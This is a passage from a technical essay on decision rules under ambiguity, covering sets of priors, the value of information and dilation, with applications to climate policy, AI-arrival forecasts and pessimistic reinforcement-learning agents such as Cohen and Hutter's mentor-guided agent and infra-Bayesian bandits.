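The last row differs in direction because the planner gives extra weight to the possibility that cuts are expensive. If a planner is averse to ambiguity about both damage and cost, the two effects partly cancel, so the direction of the policy cannot be inferred from the planner's caution alone.

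Chambers and Melkonyan (2017), in *Ambiguity and the economic rhetoric of climate change*, found a disagreement between decision rules that does not depend on which quantity is uncertain. They applied the rules to the same set of priors, attitude to risk and facts. In their example, warming a century from now either exceeds 5°C (the bad state) or has a relatively small effect (the good state). Drawing on the fifth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, they let the probability of the bad state range from 0.04 to 0.12, with a best guess of 0.075. A climate policy raises consumption by 20% in the bad state and lowers it by 2% in the good state.

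Under the worst-case rule, the planner always adopts the policy. Consumption is lower in the bad state with or without the policy, so the worst prior is the one with the highest probability of that state, 0.12. Under the second rule, developed by the economist Truman Bewley, the planner departs from business as usual only if the change is better under every prior. The policy must therefore be worthwhile even when the probability of the bad state is 0.04, and in the main calculations it never is. A planner who maximises expected utility using the best guess of 0.075 adopts the policy at higher levels of risk aversion and rejects it at lower ones.

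The indifference threshold, the probability of the bad state above which the policy is worthwhile, explains this pattern. It lies between 6.4% and 8.1%, depending on risk aversion. The interval from 4% to 12% contains all these thresholds, so at each level of risk aversion the policy is worthwhile under some priors in the set but not others. Widening the interval makes the worst-case planner more willing to adopt the policy and Bewley's planner less willing. Under complete ignorance, Bewley's planner rejects every policy that costs anything in the good state.

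Chambers and Melkonyan tested how bad the bad state would have to be before Bewley's planner acted. In one case, business as usual would have to reduce consumption in that state by 58%, instead of the 22% they had assumed. The planner would also make some costly changes if the climate policy reduced consumption in the good state by 1% instead of 2%.

They conclude that the advice differs because of ethical assumptions about rational choice, so more climate science of the present kind would not remove the difference. Better science could still make the difference irrelevant by moving the whole interval to one side of the threshold. Bewley's rule also favors whichever policy is already in place. If the climate policy were the status quo, abandoning it would look worse under the prior of 0.12, so the planner would keep it. For AI, people disagree about whether continued development or a slowdown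 counts as "doing nothing", and a planner would have to settle that question before applying the rule.

### When the arrival may be good or bad

A green discovery has positive value and a tipping point has negative value, so the planner knows that the worst-case arrival rate moves down for the discovery and up for the tipping point. The value of transformative AI could be positive or negative, and the planner fears a late arrival if it is positive and an early one if it is negative.

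A planner who doesn't know whether AI's arrival will be good or bad can treat good and bad arrivals as separate events with separate rates, as Barnett and colleagues did with their twenty damage curves. Suppose the baseline rate for AI of either kind is 0.10 a year, a good arrival gains 1, a bad one loses 1, and xi = 1. The worst case multiplies the rate of good arrivals by 0.37 and the rate of bad ones by 2.72.

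| Baseline chance that the arrival is bad | Worst-case rate of arrival | Worst-case chance that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.06 | 45% |
| 27% | 0.10 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 88% |
| 100% | 0.27 | 100% |

At a 27% chance of a bad arrival, the two shifts cancel, so the date stays the same. Between 27% and 50%, AI is a gain on average, but in the worst case it still arrives earlier than the baseline. A planner in that range who considered only whether AI would be good on balance would get the direction of the worst-case shift wrong.

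The finding that caution increases research may not apply to transformative AI either. Barnett and colleagues' planner spends more on research because a discovery would remove an important source of uncertainty. In an appendix, they compare this planner with an investor deciding when to pay for a project. Aversion to uncertainty makes the investor act sooner if the project pays a lump sum that ends the uncertainty, but later if it pays an income that remains uncertain. Transformative AI might resolve some dangers and create others. A planner who expected it to create more than it resolved would have the same reason to hold back as an investor facing an uncertain income.

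Safety work can also change the stakes. If it halves the loss from a bad arrival, from 1 to 0.5, the worst-case factor for that arrival falls from 2.72 to 1.65. The worst-case date then moves later even though the forecast has not changed, so a planner comparing two safety programmes has to calculate a separate date for each.

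## Betting contests and the value of a better forecast

A decision-maker who keeps a set of priors will usually see more evidence before the event happens. Some researchers have simulated bets on a coin to test how well such decision-makers use evidence. Others have calculated the value of evidence to them before they see it, which is sometimes zero or negative for someone who follows the worst-case rule.

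### Bets on a coin of unknown bias

The contest comes from *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability* (Kyburg and Teng, 1999). Before a toss of a possibly biased coin, the organisers post a random price t for a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. Each player can buy the ticket, sell it (a bet on tails) or do nothing. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2024) uses this contest to compare a player with one prior to players with a set of priors.

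In their version, a test has 1,000 games, each with five tosses of the same coin. The players watch four tosses and then choose whether to bet on the fifth. They remember every toss, so they have seen 4 before their first bet and 4,999 before their last. The coin's chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 throughout a test, and the players know only that it stays fixed.

Stan, the player with one prior, starts by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, as Laplace did. After k heads in n tosses, Stan's probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Stan buys if the price is below this probability and sells if it is above.

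The other players start with beta priors that range from 1 virtual head and 99 virtual tails to 99 virtual heads and 1 virtual tail. Their interval for the probability of heads is 0.01 to 0.99 before any tosses, and (k + 1)/(n + 100) to (k + 99)/(n + 100) after k heads in n tosses. If the probability of heads is p and the price is t, the expected value is p − t for buying, t − p for selling and 0 for abstaining. Under the worst-case rule, the players therefore buy when the price is below the lower probability, sell when it is above the upper probability, and otherwise abstain. The interval is 0.94 wide at the first bet, 0.49 after 100 tosses and 0.02 at the end.

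In a follow-up paper, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 tests for each coin and counted the players' choices. For the coin with a 0.9 chance of heads, the averages per test were as follows.

| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | No bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat prior (Stan) | 899 | 101 | 0 |
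| Set, Hurwicz weighting, 3/4 on the highest value | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Set, smallest worst-case regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| Set, Hurwicz weighting, 3/4 on the lowest value | 850 | 112 | 38 |
| Set, a version of Ellsberg's weighting | 840 | 102 | 58 |
| Set, worst-case rule | 830 | 93 | 77 |

Among the players with a set, the first Hurwicz player earned the most and the worst-case player earned the least. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, the researchers' summary of the original study, reports that none of nine decision rules beat Stan with any coin, and that Stan was clearly ahead when the coin was heavily biased.

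The researchers plotted the profits without listing them, but each player's expected profit can be calculated from the rules of the game. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected profits with the 0.9 coin are as follows.

| Player | First 10 games | All 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the bias | 4.1 | 410.0 |
| One flat prior | 4.0 | 409.8 |
| Set, Hurwicz weighting, 3/4 on the highest value | 3.1 | 406.9 |
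| Set, worst-case rule | 1.5 | 402.2 |

The worst-case player earned about 2% less than Stan over the whole test, but more than 60% less in the first ten games. The worst-case player also had net losses, because some losing bets are unavoidable and a player who abstains early has no winnings to cover them. Stan had the fewest net losses, and the player who chose at random among the options that the set did not rule out had by far the most.

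Radzvilas and his co-authors call this trade-off the Ambiguity Dilemma. A wider set expresses ignorance better but leads to worse bets. They do not advise people to give up sets of priors, and they think the right balance depends on the application.

### Firm priors and wide sets

The contest changes two things at once. The players with a set have many priors, and each of those priors is also much firmer than Stan's, with the weight of 100 virtual tosses rather than 2.

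The Hurwicz player in the second row shows how much the firmness matters. This player puts 3/4 of the weight on the highest value, so betting on heads is better whenever the price is below the midpoint of the interval, (k + 50)/(n + 100). Someone with a single prior worth 50 virtual heads and 50 virtual tails would make the same bets. So about 3 of the worst-case player's shortfall of 7.6 comes from slow learning that doesn't depend on having a set of priors, and the rest comes from abstaining.

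Walley's near-ignorance set with a strength of 2 separates the two effects. Its interval starts at 0 to 1 but is only 2/(n + 2) wide after n tosses, so a worst-case player with this set would finish 1,000 games about 0.05 behind Stan, whatever the coin. A wide starting interval therefore loses the player little if the priors are weak. The set still leaves out some reasonable opinions, such as a well-grounded belief that most coins are nearly fair, and including them would bring back the slow learning.

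Other ways of updating did not help the players who kept the original set. The follow-up tried Dempster–Shafer theory, which combines old and new evidence by a different formula. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, it gives an interval of 0.21 to 0.98 instead of 0.20 to 0.98, and profits were almost the same. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) tried a rule that discards any prior that gave the evidence less than 75% of the highest probability given to it by any prior in the set. This did not close the gap, and the rule rejects a fair coin after a single toss that lands heads.

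In one example, the true chance of heads is 0.9, the players have seen 8 heads in 9 tosses, and the price is 0.70. Stan's probability of heads is 0.82, so Stan buys. The original set of priors gives probabilities from 0.08 to 0.98, so the worst-case player using that set would abstain. The Hurwicz player bets on tails with either way of updating.

Intervals can do better when they come from data rather than priors. In an earlier contest, reported in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2023), players who used confidence intervals could match Stan, but only with particular confidence levels and decision rules.

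### From a coin to a single event

Averaging profits over the five coins favours a single prior by design. The average is the expected profit under a distribution that gives each coin a probability of 1/5, so a player who maximises expected profit under that distribution has the highest possible average. Stan's flat prior is close to that distribution. The contest can measure how much profit a player loses by using a set of priors, but it cannot show that a set is better than the best single prior.

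The worst-case rule gives a weaker guarantee here than Stan's approach, although a supporter might say that its purpose is a good guarantee rather than a good average. The rule protects each bet separately, which does not protect the total. Profits are lowest with the fair coin, where the worst-case player expects 245.2 over 1,000 games and Stan expects 249.7.

Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that Stan would do badly in a contest that also included bets on the share of heads in all 5,000 tosses, because he would be almost sure that it will be near one half. This is a mistake. If every bias is equally likely, so is every number of heads from 0 to 5,000, each with probability 1/5,001. Confident predictions about the total come instead from the firm priors in the other players' set.

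The coin differs from the arrival of transformative AI in more important ways. The players know that the coin's chance is fixed, they see both heads and tails, and they can make up for a loss in later games. Radzvilas and colleagues suggest that sets of priors might do better when people doubt the structure of the problem, for example whether the chance stays the same. We also don't know the true chance of AI's arrival, so we can't score the players against it. After 70 years of failure, the contest's set gives a chance of 0.6% to 58% for success in the next year, and Stan's prior gives 1.4%. Next year's outcome will not show which was the better basis for a decision.

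The contest does show that a worst-case bettor with firm priors wastes usable evidence when evidence is scarce, as it is for anyone forecasting AI. Forecasts of benchmark scores are more like bets on the coin, because there are many of them and they resolve within months. A contest on benchmark scores could compare sets of priors with single priors, but it would not test their forecasts of T.

### The price of a perfect forecast

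Suppose someone offers to reveal whether AI is near before the decision-maker chooses between preparing and not preparing. In Table 1 a person who knows the truth gets 3 if AI is near, by preparing, and 1 if it is far, by not preparing. If p is the probability of "near", this is worth 1 + 2p in advance. Without the forecast, the better option is worth 3p or 1, whichever is larger. The forecast is worth the difference:

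- 2p if p is at most 1/3;
- 1 − p if p is at least 1/3.

The value peaks at 2/3 when p is 1/3, the indifference threshold, because a person with one prior is least sure what to do there. At both ends of the interval from 0.2 to 0.6, the value is 0.4.

The worst-case user compares the lowest expected values instead. With the forecast, the lowest is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. Without it, the lowest is 0.6 for preparing and 1 for not preparing. The forecast is therefore worth 1.4 − 1 = 0.4.

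A perfect forecast would answer the one question on which the choice depends, but it is worth nothing to a worst-case user with the vacuous set. In Table 1 the worst case is a forecast of "far", and this user was not going to prepare anyway. In Table 2 the worst case is a forecast of "near", and this user was going to prepare anyway. Someone with a single prior of 1/3 would value the same forecast at 0.67.

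The result changes if we average the two tables. Preparing then yields 1 if AI is near and −0.5 if it is far, while not preparing yields −1 if AI is near and 0.5 if it is far.

| Value of a perfect forecast | Table 1 | Table 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single priors from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 to 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.67 | 0.40 to 0.67 |
| Worst-case rule, 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
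| Single priors from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.67 |
| Worst-case rule, 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the worst-case rule, the value of a forecast thus varies between these tables, as the choice itself does.

### Two definitions of the value of information

The last column contains values of 0.80 and 1, which are higher than any single prior in the set would give. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proved that this can happen and separated two quantities that analysts might confuse:

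- The fixed-measure envelope is the range of the ordinary value of information over the set. The analyst calculates the value under each prior, using that prior both to choose the option and to value the forecast.
- The rule-specific value is the gain to a person who follows a stated rule. For the worst-case rule and a perfect forecast, it is the lower envelope of the best payoff in each circumstance minus the highest lower envelope of any single option.

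The rule-specific value can be higher because the worst-case user has to pick an option first and then faces the prior that is worst for it. In the averaged table, with p between 0.2 and 0.6, preparing is worth as little as −0.2 and not preparing as little as −0.4, but under every prior in the set one of the two options is worth at least 0. A perfect forecast removes this difficulty for the worst-case user, and someone with a single prior never has it.

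Iskandar's own example has two options, one paying 1 or −1 and the other the reverse. With the vacuous set, the worst-case user values a perfect forecast at 2, while the ordinary range is 0 to 1. If the user can randomise, a fair coin toss between the options guarantees an expected value of 0, and the value of the forecast falls to 1, within the ordinary range. In the averaged table above, randomising lowers 0.80 to 0.60. Iskandar leaves randomising out by default because health services, his main application, often cannot assign treatments at random.

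He also shows how to compute the envelope for a perfect forecast when the set consists of a finite list of priors and their mixtures. The lowest ordinary value always occurs at one of the listed priors, but the highest may occur at a mixture, which a linear program can find. For example, an analyst who checked only the two ends of the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 would report 0.4 as the highest value and miss the peak of 0.67.

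His larger example is a choice between standard care and a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Twelve priors come from combining different sources on the drug's effect, the patients' risk and hospital deaths.

| Value of perfect information, per patient | |
|---|---|
| Reference prior | £329 |
| Lowest over the set | £84 |
| Highest among the twelve priors | £349 |
| Highest over the set, including mixtures | £514 |
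| Worst-case rule | £189 |

If information is worth acquiring only when its value exceeds £50 a patient, every prior supports acquiring it. At a threshold of £250 the priors disagree, and an analyst who reported only the £329 would miss this. The envelope is the right figure for detecting such disagreement. The £189 is instead what the information is worth to a payer who has adopted the worst-case rule.

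### Forecasts that may be wrong

A perfect forecast never has a negative value under the worst-case rule. An imperfect one has a value of at least zero if the user can plan in advance to ignore it. Suppose a forecast is right 90% of the time, whether AI is near or far. Using the payoffs in Table 1, a person who follows it expects 2.8 if AI is near and 0.9 if it is far. With the vacuous set, the worst-case expectation is therefore 0.9, less than the 1 from never preparing. The worst-case user would plan to ignore the forecast, so its value is 0. If they had to follow it, its value would be −0.1.

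Iskandar argues that this protects research planning, where nobody has to act on an inconclusive study. The argument depends on people sticking to their plans. Someone who updates each prior on the forecast and then reapplies the worst-case rule may no longer want to ignore the forecast, as Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele found for sequences of choices.

### Dilation

Dilation is the clearest case of evidence that makes such a person worse off. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and whether some company secretly has an automated coder already is unrelated to the toss. The probability p that it does can be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knows both answers will reveal only whether the two "agree", meaning heads and a coder, or tails and no coder.

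1. Because the toss is independent of the coder, heads and a coder has probability p/2, and tails and no coder has probability (1 − p)/2. These add up to 1/2, so every prior gives agreement a probability of 1/2.
2. If the two agree, the probability of heads is (p/2)/(1/2) = p. If they disagree, it is 1 − p.
3. Since p can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads, whichever answer comes.

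Before the answer, every prior gave heads a probability of exactly 1/2. The person knows in advance that any answer will replace 1/2 with the whole interval from 0 to 1.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed in 1993 why dilation depends on independence, whatever the shape of the set. If agreement were evidence for heads under every prior in the set, hearing "agree" would raise the probability of heads under each one, so the lower probability could not fall. If agreement were evidence for tails under every prior, the same would be true of hearing "disagree". Dilation therefore requires either that agreement favour heads under some priors and tails under others, or that the set include priors under which the two are unrelated. If the set is convex, it must then contain a prior under which agreement and heads are independent, which here is the prior with p = 1/2.

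A forecast of uncertain accuracy can have this effect. Suppose every prior gives "near" a probability of 0.4, and a panel is about to report "near" or "far". The panel is equally accurate whether the truth is "near" or "far", but its accuracy may be anything from 0.3 (worse than chance) to 0.8.

| | Probability of "near" | Lowest value of preparing, Table 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.40 | 1.20 |
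| Report says "near" | 0.22 to 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Report says "far" | 0.14 to 0.61 | 0.43 |

Before reading the report, a user of the worst-case rule would prepare, for an expected value of 1.2. After reading either version of it, they would not prepare and would get 1. They would therefore give up as much as 0.2 to avoid reading it.

A worst-case user may pay to avoid a forecast even without dilation. If the panel is known to be at least as good as chance, with an accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8, a report of "near" cannot lower the probability and a report of "far" cannot raise it. The worst-case user would follow the report, because after "far" the interval is 0.14 to 0.40. But if the panel's accuracy is really 0.5, following the report yields only 1.1, so the user would still pay up to 0.1 not to read it.

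### Is it reasonable to avoid evidence?

The philosopher Roger White used a coin of this kind in 2010 to argue against sets of priors. He thought it absurd that someone who knows a coin is fair should lose that precise opinion by learning how the toss relates to a matter they know nothing about. Joyce replied that the message ties the coin to that matter, so the person should become as unsure of one as of the other. A comparison with a single prior supports Joyce. Few people would dispute that someone who is 90% sure the company has a coder should move from 1/2 to 90% for heads on hearing "agree". Someone with no opinion about the coder has no definite number to move to.

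This defends the wider interval as a description of belief, but it does not explain why a person should pay to avoid a report they could read and then disregard. Siniscalchi's point about the value of commitment fits the panel example well. If the user commits to preparing by signing a contract before the report arrives, reading the report does them no harm.

Epstein and Schneider would make the set rectangular, which in the panel example lowers the initial probability of "near" from 0.40 to as little as 0.18. Preparing then has a lowest value of 0.53 from the start, so the user never plans to prepare and has no reason to avoid the report. But as with Ellsberg's urn, the larger set no longer fixes a probability on which all the original priors agreed. *The Evolution of Ambiguous Beliefs* notes that other researchers dispute whether the standard examples show inconsistency at all.

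Of these answers, commitment keeps the most information, but it requires a way to enforce the plan. A government that will reconsider its AI policy after each new forecast cannot rely on commitment. It could instead check the panel's record before asking for the report. If the panel's accuracy was at least 0.7, following the report would be worth at least 1.38 in Table 1, compared with 1.2 from preparing regardless. The worst-case user would then want to read the report.

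## Learning agents that maximise their lowest expected reward

Computer scientists have built sets of priors into algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, sees what happens and receives a reward. The data help to decide which priors are included when the agent calculates its lowest expected reward.

### Keeping the most probable models

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that starts as an ordinary Bayesian. It has a list of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history. Every model has a positive initial weight, the weights add up to 1, and the agent updates them by Bayes' theorem. At each step the agent does three things:

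1. It ranks the models by their current weights.
2. It collects models, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a fixed level β.
3. It follows the policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose lowest expected reward over the collected models is highest, with later rewards discounted.

An example with two constant arrival rates, 0.05 and 0.30 a year, shows how the set shrinks. With equal initial weights and β = 0.9, the set contains both rates, so the chance of AI arriving within the next five years ranges from 22% to 78%. After ten years without AI, the lower rate has 92% of the weight and is the only one left in the set, so the chance of arrival within the next five years is 22%. The higher rate would stay in the set for about twelve years with β = 0.95, and about eighteen with β = 0.99. A higher β therefore means the agent needs more evidence before it drops a model. The agent rebuilds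 the set at every step, so a dropped model can return.

Halpern and Leung's weights scale the regret under each prior, but here the weights only determine which models are in the set. A model that barely qualifies can determine the minimum as easily as the most probable one.

Cohen and Hutter assumed that the true environment is on the agent's list. They proved that, with probability 1, the predictions of all the models in the set then converge to the true probabilities, but only for the course of action the agent follows. Two models can disagree forever about an action it never tries.

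Because pessimism discourages trying new actions, Cohen and Hutter added a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent is more likely to ask the mentor to choose an action when the mentor seems able to earn much more than the agent's own lowest expected reward. If the agent's list of possible mentors includes the real one, and observed rewards never fall below some positive amount, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking. The theorem gives no date by which this happens. Cohen and Hutter note that no bound on regret is possible in general environments, because some contain traps, meaning mistakes the agent can never undo.

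### Events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter also proved a safety result about events that have never happened. For this they assumed that the list contains every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory, and that a program can detect the event within related limits. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is then at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

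where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is defined below. The mentor may still cause the event.

The proof uses a pessimistic model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Its initial weight is c times that of the true model. No data from before the event can change this ratio, because the two models agree until then. If β is high enough, the pessimistic model stays in the set, so any action that would cause the event has a lowest expected reward of 0. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

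The required β can be very close to 1. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.1, a guarantee of 99% requires β = 0.99999, and β = 0.95 gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make every choice for a long initial period, since this could greatly raise the weight of the true model.

The theorem covers beneficial events as well as harmful ones. An agent cautious enough to avoid causing the first disaster of some kind may also avoid producing the first cure for a disease. The agent can still outperform its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin between an action that pays 1 and one that pays 1/2, the agent picks the better action more than half the time in the long run, whatever β is. The agent is an idealisation, because its calculations are feasible only for very simple lists of models.

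### Uncertainty to average and uncertainty to leave alone

The assumption that one model on the list is exactly true is hard to meet when the world contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game, each assuming that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If both players' strategies do, each player faces a strategy they had assumed the other would not use.

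Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to deal with this problem. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Alexander Appel (Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy, began a series of posts on it. In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of distributions, so it can describe some regularities of the world and leave the rest open.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the core definitions for problems with finitely many outcomes. An affine measure consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of which is negative. It assigns to a payoff f the value

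λ·E_μ(f) + b.

An infradistribution is a set of affine measures, and the value of f under it is the lowest value any of them assigns to f. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this value is the lower envelope of an ordinary set of priors, evaluated at f.

Infradistributions can be combined in two ways. A classical mixture takes a weighted average of one member from each, so it suits uncertainty that the agent can put odds on. A Knightian mixture puts all their members into one set without weights, and the agent evaluates each policy using the member that gives it the lowest expected reward. Suppose one hypothesis gives "near" a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.5. Their classical mixture with equal weights gives 0.3, while their Knightian mixture gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.5. The contamination class combines both kinds of uncertainty, since it is a classical mixture of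 the best guess, with weight 1 − e, and the vacuous set, with weight e.

### Why the update needs a scale and an offset

If an agent conditions each prior in a plain set, it loses track of how probable each prior made the observation and what its plan would have earned if the observation had been different. An agent using the worst-case rule needs both pieces of information to stay consistent with a plan it made earlier.

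In the infra-Bayesian update, the agent removes the cases that the observation excludes from each μ and leaves the remaining probabilities as they are, so they add up to less than 1. It then adds the expected reward that its plan would have earned in those cases to the offset b. Finally, it applies the same rescaling to the whole set, which does not change the order of the options.

The panel of uncertain accuracy from the previous section shows the effect. The probability of "near" was 0.4 under every prior, and the panel's accuracy q lay between 0.3 and 0.8. The worst-case user planned to prepare, with an expected value of 1.2 (Table 1). Suppose the panel then reports "near".

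- In the excluded cases, where the panel reports "far", the plan would have earned 3 × 0.4 × (1 − q) = 1.2 − 1.2q. This becomes the offset.
- Preparing now adds 3 × 0.4 × q = 1.2q, for a total of 1.2 at every accuracy.
- Not preparing adds 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q), the probability of this report. The total is 1.8 − 1.4q, which is lowest at q = 0.8, where it is 0.68.

The agent therefore prepares, as planned, and has no reason to avoid the report. With plain conditioning, the user abandoned the plan.

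This method keeps the original set of priors, whereas Epstein and Schneider enlarge it. But it makes today's choice depend on rewards in cases that can no longer occur, one of the three things Siniscalchi thought a theory might have to accept. Someone with the same priors and no earlier plan who joined the decision after the report could reasonably choose differently.

### Learning which set is true

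In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) asked how quickly an agent can learn when its hypotheses specify sets of probability distributions. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses one of several "arms" in each round and sees an outcome that determines its reward. Each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each arm, and the agent knows the list of hypotheses but not which is true. In each round, the outcome may come from any distribution in the set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm, and which distribution is used can depend on everything that has happened so far.

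In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sets a city's traffic lights each day. The expected total number of trips from a residential district to the beach and the cinema is fixed but unknown, while the split between the two can change for any reason. The agent can learn the total from experience but has to guard against every possible split.

Regret over N rounds is defined as

The agent's regret over N rounds is N times the highest lower expected reward of any arm under the true hypothesis, minus the lowest expected total reward that the true sets allow.

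Suppose the true sets give arm 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 of yielding a reward of 1, and arm 2 a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The benchmark is then 0.4 per round. An agent that always picks arm 2 and earns 0.4 per round has no regret, even if arm 1 would have yielded 0.7 per round. This standard is modest, but matching the best action in hindsight can be infeasible. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of multi-step problems in which regret relative to that action grows exponentially with the number of steps.

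Kosoy's algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the data reasonably well. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the data rule out more hypotheses. If the average outcome fits the chosen hypothesis, the agent earns about the guaranteed reward, which is at least the true benchmark. Otherwise, the agent has evidence against the hypothesis.

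The algorithm is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic only about what nature will do within it, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic about which model is true. An agent can be optimistic in a bandit problem because a bad round does not reduce the reward it can get later. In a world with traps, testing the most attractive hypothesis could destroy the agent.

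### What the regret bound depends on

Kosoy proved that the regret grows no faster than

(R/S) × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N + D_Z² × C,

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The number of arms does not appear and can be infinite.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D_Z | Dimensions of the space that describes the hypotheses |
| D_W | Independent equations that each hypothesis imposes on the expected outcome |
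| S | Sine of the angle at which the hypothesis's set meets the edge of the space of outcomes; near 0 if it only grazes the edge |
| R | Size of the hypotheses on a scale set by their effects on outcomes; it can be large if some arms reveal certain differences between hypotheses much better than others |
| C | Range of possible rewards |

The bound on total regret grows with √N, so when the number of rounds quadruples, the bound doubles and the average regret per round that it allows halves. Kosoy also proved that any such bound must depend in some way on D_Z, S and R, but left open whether it must depend on D_W. Appel and Kosoy later reduced D_Z² to D_Z and extended the theory to repeated episodes of several steps.

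The bound requires each hypothesis to consist of equations, such as "the expected total number of trips is 0.6". Inequalities are much harder to learn. In one family of examples, the sets approach inequalities as S approaches 0, and with 21 dimensions the regret grows at least as fast as N to the power 0.9, so the average regret per round falls slowly at best. An agent that is told an interval, such as "the arrival rate is between 0.05 and 0.30", can use it at once, but learning which of many inequalities is true may take far longer.

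Learning is fastest when the hypotheses have what Kosoy calls a gap. There is a gap g if, whenever a false hypothesis guarantees at least as much as the true one but recommends a worse arm, any expected outcomes the two hypotheses allow for that arm are at least g apart. No expected outcome for that arm can then fit both hypotheses, and the regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

Without a gap, the hypotheses may overlap, and the agent may never find out which is true. Kosoy and Pathak explain that this need not matter, because the agent doesn't have to learn about possibilities that nature never uses. If the outcomes keep fitting an attractive false hypothesis, the agent keeps receiving the reward that hypothesis guarantees. The data therefore only need to distinguish hypotheses when confusing them would reduce the agent's reward.

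Kosoy and Pathak also found that a computer can run such a learner in a reasonable time, with regret still growing roughly as √N, when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. If the outcomes instead form a simplex, the shape of all probability distributions over a finite list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast general method is very unlikely. A set of priors over a list of arrival years has a simplex's shape.

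### Experiments with a trap

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent for small problems. In four ordinary two-armed bandit problems, the agent had only one affine measure and behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent with the same prior, as the theory predicts.

They then used the two arms with chances of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8, and allowed the chances to change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2. At worst it loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while an agent that always picks arm 1 can lose 0.5. The Bayesian baselines were each certain that the chances lay at one corner of the allowed region, and arm 1 is better at some corners. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, an agent with a uniform prior would also have picked arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing here and would keep picking arm 2 however often arm 1 gave more reward.

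They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But it knew the accuracy and all the payoffs in advance, so the result does not depend on taking a minimum over priors.

The most informative experiment had a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent averaged over which arm was the 0.7 arm, then judged each choice by the lower of its expected rewards in safe and risky worlds. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to the world being risky. Of these, the table shows those that always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

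| Worlds and agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky, infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky, Bayesian with prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky, Bayesian with prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky, infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky, Bayesian with prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Regret here is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world. A Bayesian agent that explored by Thompson sampling (acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs) did almost as badly with the wrong prior, with a catastrophe in 64.5% of its runs.

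The infra-Bayesian agent gave up average reward in the mostly safe worlds, where its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull of the trapped arm. Under those assumptions, the trapped arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. When 1% of worlds are risky, avoiding that arm lowers the average reward by about 0.30 per pull.

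With the same numbers, a Bayesian agent should avoid the higher-reward arm if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%, so a prior of 50% would have protected it too. The experiment shows that taking the minimum protects against a prior that is badly wrong and below this indifference threshold, but not that an agent needs a set of priors to avoid the trap. A set that allowed only probabilities from 0 to 3% would have led to the same choice as the 1% prior.

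The infra-Bayesian agent also cannot discover that it is in a safe world, because it plays the lower-paying arm, which behaves identically in both kinds of world, and avoids the only arm that could supply the evidence. Cohen and Hutter's mentor is one answer, since the agent can learn from the mentor's actions, including those it would not have risked itself.

### An event that happens once

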